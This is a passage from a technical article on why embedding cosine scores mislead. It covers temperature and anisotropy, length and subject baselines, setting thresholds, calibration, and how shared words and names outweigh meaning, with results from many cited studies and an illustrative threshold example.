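The contrastive loss depends only on differences between cosines, so it is the same whether right answers score 0.9 and wrong ones 0.6, or 0.5 and 0.2. The factor *C* determines how large the gap must be. With the usual *C* of 20, a right answer needs a lead of 0.25 to be about 150 times as probable as a wrong one. The E5 models used a temperature of 0.01, which makes *C* 100. A lead of 0.05 then has the same effect, so training does little to push the wrong answers further away. The model's documentation, Hugging Face's *E5-large*, gives the low temperature as the reason its scores lie between about 0.7 and 1.0. In a discussion thread, *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*, a user of the related multilingual-e5-large reports 0.79 for "armadillo" and "read", and 0.82 for "here" and the random string "ajkshdk".

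The developer says in that thread that only the order of the scores matters. This is true for a search engine that shows the ten best results, but it doesn't help a program that merges two reports or reuses a stored answer whenever the score passes a fixed threshold.

Scores from a single model can also be hard to compare across queries, since the training loss compares candidates for the same query. *Relevance Filtering for Embedding-based Retrieval* (Rossi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used SimLM, a model trained on web search, to retrieve 1,000 passages for each of 6,980 queries. It then applied one threshold to all the queries, low enough to keep 95% of the relevant passages SimLM had found. For many queries, this kept all 1,000 passages or none. For "how much does right at home pay", it kept 366, although only one of the top ten was relevant. Adding a small network that rescales the scores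 for each query left only 7 irrelevant passages. Queries that lost relevant passages to filtering tended to contain misspellings or rare words, so technical text may have the same problem, but the paper gives examples and no counts.

### Crowded embeddings

Embeddings are anisotropic when they crowd into a narrow cone instead of spreading out in all directions. Unrelated texts then score well above zero. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) measured the average cosine of random sentence pairs under 19 models. The average was 0.996 for GPT-2 and 0.549 for BERT-base, neither of which was trained for sentence similarity.

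Contrastive training should reduce the crowding because it pushes non-matching texts apart, as *SimCSE* (2021) argues. It removed almost all of the crowding in all-mpnet-base (baseline 0.016) and all-MiniLM-L6 (0.018), but only some of it in BGE-base (0.316). E5-large has a baseline of 0.696, which is higher than plain BERT's.

A high baseline need not spoil the ranking, however. Suppose every embedding has length 1 and contains the same shared component, which alone gives any two texts a cosine of *c*. If *r* is the cosine of what remains of the two embeddings, the score is

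$$\cos(u,v)=c+(1-c)\,r$$

With *c* = 0.7, unrelated texts (*r* = 0) score 0.7 and texts with *r* = 0.5 score 0.85. With *c* = 0, the same pairs score 0 and 0.5. The higher *c* keeps the pairs in the same order but makes the range of scores much narrower. Real embeddings contain the shared component in varying amounts, so the formula is only a rough guide.

The more harmful kind of crowding occurs when a few directions account for most of the variation between embeddings, because those directions then dominate every cosine. In GPT-2, one of the 768 positions accounts for 41% of the variation. Parupudi classed nine models as crowded in this way, and their cosines had an average Spearman correlation of 0.324 with the correct labels on seven datasets. Removing the ten strongest directions raised that average to 0.417. The other ten models, including E5-large, averaged 0.602, and the same step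 slightly lowered their results. Contrastive training usually prevents this kind of crowding too, but E5-Mistral-7B was trained that way and was still among the crowded models.

### Can the scores be arbitrary?

A more basic objection is that training can leave the cosines undetermined. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) derive this in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* for linear matrix factorisation, a method for recommending films or products. The method gives each user and each item a vector and predicts the user's interest in the item from the dot product, which is calculated by multiplying the two vectors position by position and adding the results.

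For example, suppose a user's vector is (1, 2) and the vectors of two films are (1, 1) and (1, −1). The predictions are 3 and −1, and the films' cosine similarity is 0. If we double the first number in each film's vector and halve the second, and do the reverse for the user's, the user's vector becomes (0.5, 4) and the films' become (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5). The predictions are still 3 and −1, but the films' cosine similarity is now 0.88. The training data cannot determine which cosine value is right.

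Regularisation, a penalty that keeps the learned numbers small, determines whether training leaves this freedom. Steck and colleagues analyse two common forms. If the penalty applies to the product of the user and item matrices, every such rescaling is equally good, and one of them can give every pair of different items a cosine of 0. If it applies to each matrix separately, the cosines are unique, though not necessarily the best measure of similarity. Steck and colleagues expect similar or worse problems in deep networks, but do not derive them.

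Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the freedom to rescale positions disappears if the training loss itself uses vectors scaled to length 1, because stretching one position then changes the cosines and therefore the loss. This argument covers models trained with a contrastive loss on cosines, such as all-mpnet-base-v2 and E5. Bouhsine also counts sentence-transformers in general as safe, which goes too far, because the original SBERT-NLI models were trained through a classifier that takes the unscaled embeddings as input. Doubling one position in every embedding and halving the classifier's weights for it would leave the predictions unchanged, so in theory the freedom exists there too. In practice, SBERT starts from BERT's weights and trains only briefly, and its good results on the STS Benchmark show that its cosines are far from arbitrary.

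Removing this freedom does not give the score an absolute meaning either. E5's loss uses cosines, yet the model still assigns "armadillo" and "read" a similarity of 0.79.

### Subject and length shift the baseline

The baseline also depends on the texts. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, measured random pairs of comments from two political forums on Reddit. The average cosine was 0.111 under all-mpnet-base-v2 and 0.520 under BGE-base, compared with 0.016 and 0.316 for Parupudi's more varied sentences. The texts also differed in length, but one would expect a higher baseline when all the texts share a subject. A collection of aircraft maintenance reports, for example, is at least as narrow, so a score that would be unusually high among general sentences may be ordinary there.

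Liu and Shu isolated the effect of length by cutting the same 20,000 comments to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words. With BGE-base, the average cosine between comments rose from 0.452 at 10 words to 0.612 at 150. With all-mpnet-base-v2, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151. With DeBERTa-v3, a model without similarity training, it rose from 0.904 to 0.968.

This effect had already produced a false finding. An earlier study by Liu, using DeBERTa, concluded that conservatives' comments became more alike after late 2022. But their average length had fallen from 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then stopped falling. When Liu and Shu replaced each comment with a random one of similar length, 81% of the difference between conservatives and liberals remained.

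Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, argue that the mixture of content in a long text matters more than its length. If a text's embedding is the average of *k* sentence embeddings of length 1, and *s* is the average cosine between those sentences, then the text's average cosine with its own sentences is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)\,s}{k}}$$

For ten closely related sentences with *s* = 0.7, this is 0.85. For ten varied sentences with *s* = 0.2, it is only about 0.53, even if the query repeats one of those sentences word for word. Averaging also moves long, varied passages towards the centre of the collection, so they score higher with one another. Real models read the whole passage instead of averaging finished sentence embeddings, but the pattern held when Gao and colleagues tested bge-large on groups of ten sentences from scientific papers. The text's embedding was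 further from its sentences when they were more varied (a Spearman correlation of 0.88).

### Thresholds for telecom text

A threshold therefore has to fit both the model and the collection. *Investigating Distributions of Telecom Adapted Sentence Embeddings for Document Retrieval* (Roychowdhury, Soman et al., 2024) works out thresholds for technical standards on mobile networks. Experts wrote 5,167 questions about 452 paragraphs, and the task was to find the one sentence out of 5,257 that answers each question.

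The researchers, from the telecom company Ericsson, repeatedly drew random samples of questions (bootstrapping). For each sample, they retrieved the top results for every question and noted the lowest score among them. They tried percentiles of these lowest scores as thresholds and kept the highest one that caused no statistically significant drop in accuracy, the percentage of questions with the right sentence among the top results.

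| Model | Threshold | Accuracy without threshold | Accuracy with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| bge-large | 0.50 | 66.9 | 67.2 |
| bge-large, trained on telecom questions | 0.43 | 81.6 | 79.5 |
| bge-large, trained on telecom text, then questions | 0.40 | 81.7 | 77.7 |
| llm-embedder | 0.78 | 70.1 | 69.9 |
| llm-embedder, trained on telecom questions | 0.56 | 81.6 | 80.7 |
| llm-embedder, trained on telecom text, then questions | 0.53 | 80.4 | 78.0 |

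The two original models are similarly accurate, but a threshold of 0.78 for one corresponds to 0.50 for the other. Further training lowered both thresholds, so a team that adapts its model to a field has to set the threshold again. *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* (2026), which searches for reusable program code, also found different thresholds for different models, with the highest 1.73 times the lowest.

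The telecom thresholds only remove weak results without a detectable loss of right answers. They do not mark the point where a sentence starts to answer the question, let alone the point where it means the same thing as the question. The standard for "detectable" is also lenient. The 95% confidence intervals for accuracy were 12 to 17 points wide for the models in the table, so even a 4-point drop counted as undetectable.

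Roychowdhury and colleagues also found almost no correlation (0.01 and 0.05) between accuracy and two measures of how evenly the embeddings spread out. This fits E5's good rankings despite its high baseline. The finding does not contradict Parupudi's results for plain language models, because their telecom comparison covered only versions of two models built for retrieval.

### Translating scores into human ratings

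Tacheny's remedy is calibration, which converts each model's cosines to the human scale and leaves the embeddings alone. One version uses an S-shaped curve:

$$g(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

Here *s* is the cosine, and *a* and *b* are fitted separately for each model to pairs that people have rated. The curve always rises, so calibration doesn't change how the pairs rank. For each of the six models, between 80% and 85% of the new STS pairs with a calibrated score above 0.8 also had a human rating of at least 0.8, compared with 29% to 73% before calibration.

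The converted scores were too low for every model on two datasets where people had rated relatedness instead of similarity. For all-mpnet-base-v2, calibration raised the average gap between scores and ratings from 0.046 to 0.140 on one of these datasets. Tacheny suspects that the different rating instructions caused the mismatch, but the sentences differed too. Either way, ratings of everyday sentences are a poor basis for calibrating scores on technical reports.

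Human ratings are themselves uncertain. For *Collective Human Opinions in Semantic Textual Similarity* (2023), Wang, Tao and colleagues collected new ratings of the canoe pair from 15 language researchers. The average was 1.7, close to the original 1.8, but individual ratings ran from 0 to 3.5. "Someone is grating a carrot" and "A woman is grating an orange food" drew ratings from 0.5 to 4.5. By contrast, everyone gave at least 4.5 to a pair of headlines that differed only in using "Supreme Court" or "SC".

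Wang and colleagues collected ratings for 14,951 Chinese sentence pairs. On 40% of the pairs, the standard deviation between four trained raters was above 0.5 points. The researchers deliberately chose ambiguous pairs, so the 40% figure overstates normal disagreement. The corresponding figures for two biomedical datasets were 9% and 11%. A difference of 0.05 between a model's score and the average rating means little when raters disagree this much.

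### Setting a threshold on one's own text

Suppose a company wants to find duplicate fault reports about its pumps. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The company first decides what counts as a match, for instance that the same repair would fix both faults. Two engineers then independently label 400 pairs from the company's reports, 200 matches and 200 non-matches. The matches should include pairs that are worded differently, such as an abbreviation and its full form. Half of the non-matches are random pairs, and the other half are hard ones that share technical terms, such as "inlet valve leaking" and "outlet valve leaking".

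The hard non-matches are essential because a threshold is most likely to misclassify them. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026), on systems that reuse stored answers to similar questions, gives the example of "how do I pause my subscription" and "how do I cancel my subscription", which score as highly similar but need different answers. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) points out that if a wrong pair scores at least as high as a right one, every threshold that accepts the right pair also accepts the wrong one. Plotting the scores of matches and non-matches as two histograms on the same axis shows how many pairs have this problem. If the histograms overlap almost completely, no threshold will reliably separate matches from non-matches.

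In the example they overlap partly:

| Threshold | Matches accepted (of 200) | Hard non-matches accepted (of 100) | Random non-matches accepted (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 190 | 70 | 6 |
| 0.70 | 176 | 48 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 140 | 22 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 70 | 6 | 0 |

The labelled sample contains as many matches as non-matches, but real use may not. Say a random sample of the pairs that the system will actually have to judge suggests 300 matches, 200 hard non-matches and 500 easy ones per 1,000. At 0.80, the system would then miss 30% of the 300 matches, which is 90, and wrongly accept 22% of the 200 hard non-matches, which is 44. The best threshold depends on what each error costs:

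| Threshold | Missed matches | False matches | Cost if both errors cost 1 | Cost if a false match costs 5 | Cost if a missed match costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 15 | 170 | 185 | 865 | **245** |
| 0.70 | 36 | 106 | 142 | 566 | 286 |
| 0.80 | 90 | 44 | **134** | 310 | 494 |
| 0.90 | 195 | 12 | 207 | **255** | 987 |

If the system merges reports automatically and a wrong merge could hide a fault, a threshold of 0.90 is best, although its total error penalty is only slightly lower than the 300 for merging nothing. If an engineer checks every suggestion, missed duplicates matter more and 0.60 is best. If the company had tested only random non-matches, 0.70 would have looked best with both types of error weighted equally, and the company would have expected 14 false matches instead of the actual 106.

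These figures come from a small sample, so the company should report their uncertainty. With 22 of 100 hard non-matches accepted, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 15% to 31%, which means 30 to 62 false matches instead of 44. Even accepting 0 of 100 random non-matches is compatible with a true rate of about 3%, which would add about 15 false matches. The company can check how stable the threshold is by redrawing the 400 pairs at random many times, with repeats allowed, and finding the best threshold each time. If the results range from 0.70 to 0.85, reporting only "0.80" would suggest too much precision.

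Choosing the threshold on one part of the labelled pairs and measuring the errors on the rest avoids understating the error rates. The company can calculate these rates twice, counting the pairs on which the engineers disagreed first as matches and then as non-matches, to see how much the rates depend on those judgements. It has to repeat the test if it changes the model or starts comparing full reports instead of their titles.

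## Why do sentences that share words score high?

Embedding models often give a high score to phrases that share most of their words but differ in meaning, sometimes higher than the score for a true paraphrase in different words. For example, "inlet valve leaking" and "outlet valve leaking" differ in only one word, but an engineer who searches for the first does not want the second. One cause of the high scores is pooling, which adds up the matches between individual tokens. Another is contrastive training, in which a model can get most answers right by relying on shared words.

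### Adding up the tokens

Take one sentence with *m* token vectors *x* and another with *n* token vectors *y*. Averaging gives the embeddings *u* and *v*, and their dot product is

$$u\cdot v=\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_i x_i\Big)\cdot\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_j y_j\Big)=\frac{1}{mn}\sum_i\sum_j x_i\cdot y_j$$

The dot product of two mean-pooled sentence vectors, *u* and *v*, is the average dot product over all pairs that take one token from each sentence. Matching tokens add large terms to this average wherever they appear. Cosine similarity divides the average by the lengths of *u* and *v*.

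A toy case with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose every sentence has four tokens, each with a vector of length 1. Unrelated tokens have a dot product of 0.1, synonyms 0.5, and two occurrences of the same word 0.9. Within one sentence, four of the 16 token pairs pair a token with itself and the other 12 are unrelated, so the squared length of each embedding is (4 × 1 + 12 × 0.1)/16 = 5.2/16. The 16s cancel in the cosine, which is the sum of the 16 dot products between the two sentences' tokens, divided by 5.2.

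| Compared with "Nurse treats injured boy" | Sum of dot products | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| "Stocks fell sharply today" (unrelated) | 16 × 0.1 = 1.6 | 0.31 |
| "Medic helps hurt child" (four synonyms) | 4 × 0.5 + 12 × 0.1 = 3.2 | 0.62 |
| "Nurse ignores injured boy" (three shared words) | 3 × 0.9 + 13 × 0.1 = 4.0 | 0.77 |
| "Boy treats injured nurse" (four shared words) | 4 × 0.9 + 12 × 0.1 = 4.8 | 0.92 |

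The paraphrase ranks third. "Treats" and "ignores" conflict, but their dot product is only one of the 16 terms. Even if it were −0.5, the cosine would be 0.65, still higher than the paraphrase's. In longer sentences, a single changed word lowers the cosine less. If two 20-token sentences share 19 tokens, their cosine is 0.95.

The ranking depends on the assumption that a repeated word matches much better than a synonym. If synonyms scored 0.7, the paraphrase and "Nurse ignores injured boy" would tie.

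### What the toy case leaves out

In a real model, a token's vector changes with context, so "nurse" can get a different vector when the nurse is the one being ignored, and "ignores" can change the vectors of all the words around it. If these changes were large enough, three shared words would no longer produce three strong matches.

Context seems to change the vectors less than one might hope. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) compares words inside nine language models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In every model, the same word used in two senses produced more overlap than two different words with the same meaning. Most of these are general language models rather than embedding models, so the result supports the toy case's assumption only indirectly.

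The toy case also gives every token vector the same length. Kurita, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Learning-based Sentence Encoders Implicitly Weight Informative Words*, show in theory and experiments that contrastive training gives more weight to informative words, and their theory ties this weight to the length of the word's vector. A longer vector makes all the word's dot products larger, so the scores depend heavily on which words have longer vectors. If the verbs in the toy case had length 2, the lookalike with "ignores" would fall to 0.56, below the paraphrase at 0.60. If "nurse" and "medic" had length 2 instead, the lookalike would rise to 0.83.

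Jina AI tested how much context helps with word order. Its model jina-embeddings-v3, which averages token vectors, gave a similarity score of 0.9884 to "Flight from Berlin to Amsterdam" and "Flight from Amsterdam to Berlin". It gave 0.9295 to "Berlin is the capital of Germany" and a scrambled version, "the Germany Berlin is capital of". Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because bge-base-en-v1.5 uses only the first token's vector and still gave the scrambled pair 0.9304.

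Jina AI compared BGE models with 33, 110 and 335 million parameters on 180 sentences and their shuffled versions, and found that the largest was only slightly more sensitive to word order. The company suspects that models learn sentence structure during pre-training on general text and lose some of it during contrastive training.

### A shortcut in training

In contrastive training, the wrong answers usually come from the same batch. The review *Does Negative Sampling Matter?* (2024) points out that this amounts to drawing them at random. A random Reddit comment rarely shares many words with a question about pumps, while the correct answer usually shares a few.

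Suppose that a model did nothing but count shared words, and that its cosine was 0.4 for true partners and 0.05 for random texts. In a batch of 1,024 pairs with the usual factor *C* of 20, it would give the right partner a probability of

$$\frac{e^{20\times0.4}}{e^{20\times0.4}+1023\,e^{20\times0.05}}\approx0.52$$

With these numbers, which are also invented, the loss would be 0.66, compared with 6.93 for guessing. Word counting alone could therefore remove nine tenths of the loss. The remaining loss would still push the model to learn synonyms, since some true partners share no words. But it would do little to teach the model that shared words can mislead, because a random batch contains few examples of that. *Adversarial Contrastive Estimation* (2018) argues more generally that easy wrong answers do not force a model to find the features that matter.

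If the batch also contains a hard negative, here a wrong answer that shares most of its words with the question and has a cosine of 0.8 with it, the word counter gives the right answer a probability of only 0.0003. Its loss rises to 8.0, higher than random guessing would give. To lower the loss, the model has to find a difference between the two candidates other than shared words.

Researchers can get such wrong answers in several ways. *JCSE* (2023), which trains Japanese embeddings, uses sentences that contradict the anchor. With *h* for these contradictions, and leaving out an optional weight, the loss for one anchor becomes

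$$-\log\frac{e^{C\cos(a_i,p_i)}}{\sum_j\big(e^{C\cos(a_i,p_j)}+e^{C\cos(a_i,h_j)}\big)}$$

*Domain Adaptation for Japanese Sentence Embeddings with Contrastive Learning* (2025) generates hard negatives by replacing noun phrases and keeping the rest of the sentence, so a model can't identify the negatives from sentence structure.

The clearest evidence that models take this shortcut comes from paraphrase detection. In a Quora dataset of over 400,000 question pairs, each labelled as a paraphrase or not, pairs that share many words are usually paraphrases. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) reports that BERT reaches 91.3% accuracy on this dataset, but only 32.2% on 677 question pairs that share most of their words whether or not they are paraphrases. Guessing would give about 50%, so BERT had learned a rule that was usually wrong for these pairs.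 BERT was used as a cross-encoder, so the fault lay in the training data and not in pooling.

Those 677 pairs come from *PAWS*, a dataset of 108,463 pairs with high word overlap, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) made the pairs by swapping words and translating sentences back and forth. Adding PAWS pairs to the training data raised the accuracy of strong models on such pairs from below 40% to 85%, with no loss on the older tests. Models that cannot represent the wider context of a word failed even after this training, so hard negatives only help if the encoder can represent the difference.

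Jina AI tried the same remedy on embedding models. It trained jina-embeddings-v2-base-en and bge-base-en-v1.5 on about 11,000 examples with hard negatives, 10,000 of which concerned negation. The cosines of pairs with different meanings fell:

| Pair | Jina v2, before | After | BGE, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She ate dinner before watching the movie" / the same two events in reverse order | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
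| "Coffee tastes better than tea" / "Tea tastes better than coffee" | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| "The rising temperature melted the snow" / "The melting snow cooled the temperature" | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| "He is standing by the table" / "He is standing far from the table" | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.43 |

Scores drop most for the kind of change that made up most of the training data. The other pairs improved only a little, and lower scores are useful only if true paraphrases still score high.

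Fixing this seems to require changing the encoder itself. In *From Semantics to Style*, Yamauchi and Aizawa (2026) trained only a small layer on top of the unchanged embedding model mxbai-embed-large-v1, separately for each of many datasets. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen matching pair scores higher than a randomly chosen non-matching pair (0.5 for guessing). The best layer reached 0.885 on the Quora questions but only 0.699 on PAWS pairs from Wikipedia. Layers trained on different similarity and paraphrase datasets also gave almost the same scores, with correlations above 0.9, even though the datasets define sameness of meaning differently.

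Yamauchi and Aizawa open their paper with two sentence pairs, one reworded and one with a different subject. People would say that only the change of subject alters the meaning, but an embedding model gave the reworded pair the lower score. This fits the toy case, because replacing many words with synonyms weakens more matches than replacing only the subject. The example is an illustration, and their experiments did not measure the effect separately.

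### Nouns, verbs and roles

A controlled test alters one part of a sentence at a time and records how the score changes. The tests here cover only successors to the original SBERT models and other later models. The original models were trained on natural language inference data, which includes contradictions, so they may be less prone to giving high scores to sentences that share words but differ in meaning.

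Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *Representation biases in sentence transformers*, generated sentences from templates and compared every pair. They tested all-mpnet-base-v2 and all-distilroberta-v1, a smaller model with the same contrastive training, along with averaged token vectors from BERT-large. One template produced 672 sentences such as "The cat quickly chases the robot", which give 225,456 pairs. A linear regression then estimated how much each shared part adds to the cosine, in standard deviations:

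| What the two sentences share | all-mpnet-base-v2 | all-distilroberta-v1 | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverb | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Verb | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Subject only | 1.44 | 1.45 | 0.75 |
| Object only | 1.31 | 1.45 | 0.69 |
| Both nouns, in swapped roles | 2.85 | 2.98 | 1.39 |
| Both nouns, in the same roles | 2.98 | 3.08 | 1.60 |

With all-mpnet-base-v2, sharing a subject raises the similarity score of two sentences twice as much as sharing a verb. Swapping the subject and object lowers the score by only 0.13, so "The robot quickly chases the cat" still scores as very similar to "The cat quickly chases the robot". Sharing the verb and adverb but no nouns raises the score by 1.22, less than half the increase from sharing both nouns in swapped roles.

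Nouns also have an advantage over verbs when they are not subjects or objects. In sentences like "Abandoning the plan was a big mistake", the noun in the predicate ("mistake") counted for more than the verb form in the subject ("abandoning"), by 0.99 to 0.82 for all-mpnet-base-v2. The advantage is smaller in more complex sentences. With three verbs and three nouns per sentence, noun overlap counted for 0.93 and verb overlap for 0.78. In sentences such as "The cat happily shows the dog to the rat", sharing the verb added 0.93 and each further shared noun added 0.90. The position of the nouns hardly mattered there either, since adding it to the regression raised the share of variation explained only from 74.4% to 74.5%.

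In some ways the two contrastive models were better than plain BERT. With averaged BERT vectors, replacing a full stop with an exclamation mark affected the similarity score more than changing the verb, and a long aside such as "that my brother saw yesterday" had more effect than the subject and object together. The contrastive models gave less weight to punctuation and asides and concentrated on the main nouns. Nikolaev and Padó think this comes from the training data, because questions and conversations keep returning to the same people and things while the actions vary. A score that depends on the nouns is a better guide to what a sentence is about, which is often enough for search, than to what happened.

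The test's templates contain no synonyms, so the test can't show whether the models respond to the word "cat" or to the idea of a cat.

### Single words and negation

Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2024), in *Approximate Attributions for Off-the-Shelf Siamese Transformers*, studied how individual words in real sentences contribute to similarity scores. Their method divides a real encoder's score among all pairs of tokens, much like the 16 terms of the toy case. It moves step by step from a neutral input of padding tokens to the actual sentences, and adds up how strongly the score responds to each token pair at each step. The contributions add up exactly to the score for a slightly modified all-mpnet-base-v2, but they are approximate for the standard model and unreliable for sentence pairs with low scores.

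Shared words affect the score even when the sentences are unrelated. Möller and colleagues compared "A puppy was born in X" with "How many hurricanes occur in X each year?", using different place names for X. The standard model gave scores above 0.3 for Auckland and Cambodia, but 0.19 for Europe and 0.13 for the USA. The sentences are equally unrelated each time, so the difference comes from the shared name alone. Across 148,315 Quora question pairs, certain words consistently raised the score substantially when both questions contained them. In the modified model, "boredom" added 0.22 on average and "anger" added 0.24.

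The researchers wrote sentence pairs around 23 groups of adjectives, such as "This house is beautiful" with "This house is pretty" and "This house is ugly". Opposites added less to the similarity score than synonyms did, but they rarely lowered it. As in the toy case, a contradiction usually does not offset the matching words around it.

They also compared 87 sentences containing "not" with the same sentences without it. "Not" lowered the score in only about 16% of cases for the standard model and 9% for the modified one. In 90% of cases it accounted for less than 8% of the standard model's score. A limitation of all these results is that, deep inside an encoder, a token's vector also carries information about its neighbours, so some of the effect of "not" may be in the vector of the verb beside it.

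In the attributions for the STS Benchmark, the strongest contributions often came from pairs of words in the same role, most often two subjects. This does not necessarily contradict the finding that roles are irrelevant. Similar sentences tend to have the same words in the same roles, so the pattern could appear even in a model that ignored roles completely.

In *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026) inserted "not" into each sentence at random positions and, as a control, separately inserted "a" or "the". Both changes add one word, but only "not" should change the meaning much. They calculated the cosine between each altered sentence and its original, then measured how much the distributions for the two changes overlap, from 0 (fully separate) to 1 (identical). For MPNet, the overlap was 0.95 to 0.99 on every English and Dutch dataset. For LaBSE, a multilingual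 model, it was 0.35 on English survey questions and 0.36 on short English web sentences.

MPNet appears unable to distinguish "not" from "the", but some sentences with one added word had a cosine near −1 with the original, which would make them almost exact opposites. Keuren and colleagues conclude that the model is extremely sensitive to token positions. However, small changes leave the score high in the other tests of MPNet-based models, so a technical fault in the set-up seems at least as likely.

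The test often produces ungrammatical sentences because it inserts "not" at random, in front of any word. A good result also need not mean that a model understands "not". On short Dutch descriptions of skills, a word-count method that gives rarer words more weight had an overlap of only 0.30, far better than MPNet's 0.98. This method does not model negation, but it can separate the two groups because "not" is rarer than an article.

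### Names

Names are an extreme case of the noun effect, because they can be the most distinctive words in a text and have little to do with its plot. *What is in a name?* (Manchanda and Shivaswamy, 2025) opens with a short story: "Alejandro gently examined the injured bird. He gave it food." A second version keeps the plot but changes the wording and calls the hero Jelani. In a third, Alejandro tracks the injured bird and eats it. Of 19 embedding models, 18 scored the first version as closer to the third than to the second.

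To test this more widely, they wrote 50 triplets. Each has a query, a text with the same meaning but different names, and a text with a different meaning but the same names. They then repeated the test after a language model had deleted all the names:

| Model | Bird story: same plot, new name | Bird story: new plot, same name | AUC on 50 triplets | AUC without names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.056 | 0.845 |
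| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.755 | 0.778 | 0.233 | 0.934 |
| e5-large-v2 | 0.918 | 0.935 | 0.276 | 0.936 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.741 | 0.808 | 0.114 | 0.980 |
| Google text-embedding-004 | 0.864 | 0.848 | 0.584 | 0.996 |

Every model except Google's did much worse than guessing when the texts included names, though all the models could distinguish the meanings quite well without them. The models had evidently captured the plots, but the names had a greater effect on the score. Newer models were not reliably better. With names included, OpenAI's 2024 model had a lower AUC than the older all-mpnet-base-v2.

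Another experiment made 20 versions of each film summary by replacing its people and countries with random ones. The average cosine between versions of the same summary was 0.71 for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, 0.77 for all-mpnet-base-v2 and 0.95 for gte-base. Manchanda and Shivaswamy treat any distance from 1 as bias. Comparing models this way is misleading because models like gte-base give high scores to almost all pairs of texts, so the replacements may affect gte-base just as much as the other two.

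Another objection is that names are part of the meaning. A news report about a flood in Japan should not match one about a flood in Belgium, and the researchers say that deleting the name from an article about Albert Einstein would make no sense. Their 50 triplets are also built so that matching by name always gives the wrong answer. Names cause less trouble in ordinary text. Deleting them from 608 sentence pairs with a person's name in a Microsoft paraphrase collection raised the AUC of all-mpnet-base-v2 only from 0.793 to 0.804, and that of Google's model from 0.828 to 0.829.

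### A paraphrase against a lookalike

The most thorough test of whether shared words outweigh meaning is from June 2026. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, use triplets with an anchor *a*, a paraphrase *p*, and a distractor *x* that shares many words with the anchor but means something else. A model succeeds on a triplet if the anchor and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. The success rate of a layer ℓ over a set *D* of triplets is

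$$SR_\ell=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(a,p,x)\in D}\mathbb{1}\big[d_\ell(a,p)<\min\{d_\ell(a,x),\,d_\ell(p,x)\}\big]$$

Here *d* is the straight-line distance between two embeddings scaled to length 1, and 𝟙 equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. For such embeddings *d*² = 2 − 2 cos, so the closest pair also has the highest cosine. Random guessing would succeed a third of the time. The toy case fails the test because "Nurse ignores injured boy" scores 0.77 and the paraphrase scores 0.62.

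Rizwan and colleagues ran the test on every layer of two families of general language models (Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3) and two recent embedding models (Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B). The triplets came from two datasets.

CounterFact consists of simple statements of fact with the ending left off. In one triplet, the anchor is "Justin Fleming was originally from", the paraphrase is "Justin Fleming was native to", and the distractor is "Andrew Durante is originally from". The researchers used 5,000 such facts with 25 triplets each, and both embedding models were nearly perfect. But the paraphrase keeps the name and the distractor changes it, so a model that gives names the most weight would also pass, even though that weighting causes errors on the Alejandro and Jelani example.

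SugarCrepe++ is harder. Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues (2024), in *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset*, built it from captions of photographs. They started with pairs of a correct caption and a similar but wrong one, had a language model reword the correct caption, and had two experts fix the errors. The 4,757 triplets fall into five groups:

| Change in the distractor | Triplets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Another object | 1,652 | Clocks on the wall become clocks on the ceiling |
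| Another relation | 1,406 | A motorcycle inside a building is now outside it |
| Another attribute | 788 | Open pizza boxes become closed ones |
| Swapped attributes | 666 | Brown water from a hydrant becomes water from a brown hydrant |
| Swapped objects | 245 | A child who holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake now does the reverse |

The two embedding models did best when the distractor named a different object. They did poorly when only an attribute or a relation changed, including who does what to whom. Nikolaev and Padó had found the same pattern three years earlier in much smaller models. Here it appears in natural captions, with real paraphrases as the alternative to the distractors. Rizwan and colleagues think that contrastive training teaches models to use the easiest signal that separates right from wrong answers, which is often an obvious difference in the things mentioned.

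In their results for individual layers, errors caused by shared words occurred at every depth and were most frequent around the middle. This rules out a simple account in which a model reads words in its early layers and turns them into meaning in the later ones. The middle layers were also where a simple classifier had most trouble identifying a token from its vector, so a layer can represent the exact words less clearly and still place sentences with similar wording close together. Although averaging the token vectors adds up word matches, in the general language models it usually worked better than using the last token alone, most clearly on CounterFact. Training the general models to follow instructions improved only the upper layers.

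The same error affects tools that compare texts without pooling. Rizwan and colleagues had a language model write false summaries that reuse much of a document's wording. BERTScore, which matches tokens one by one, scored the false summary at least as high as the real one in 64% of cases. BARTScore, which measures the probability a language model assigns to the text, did so in 20%.

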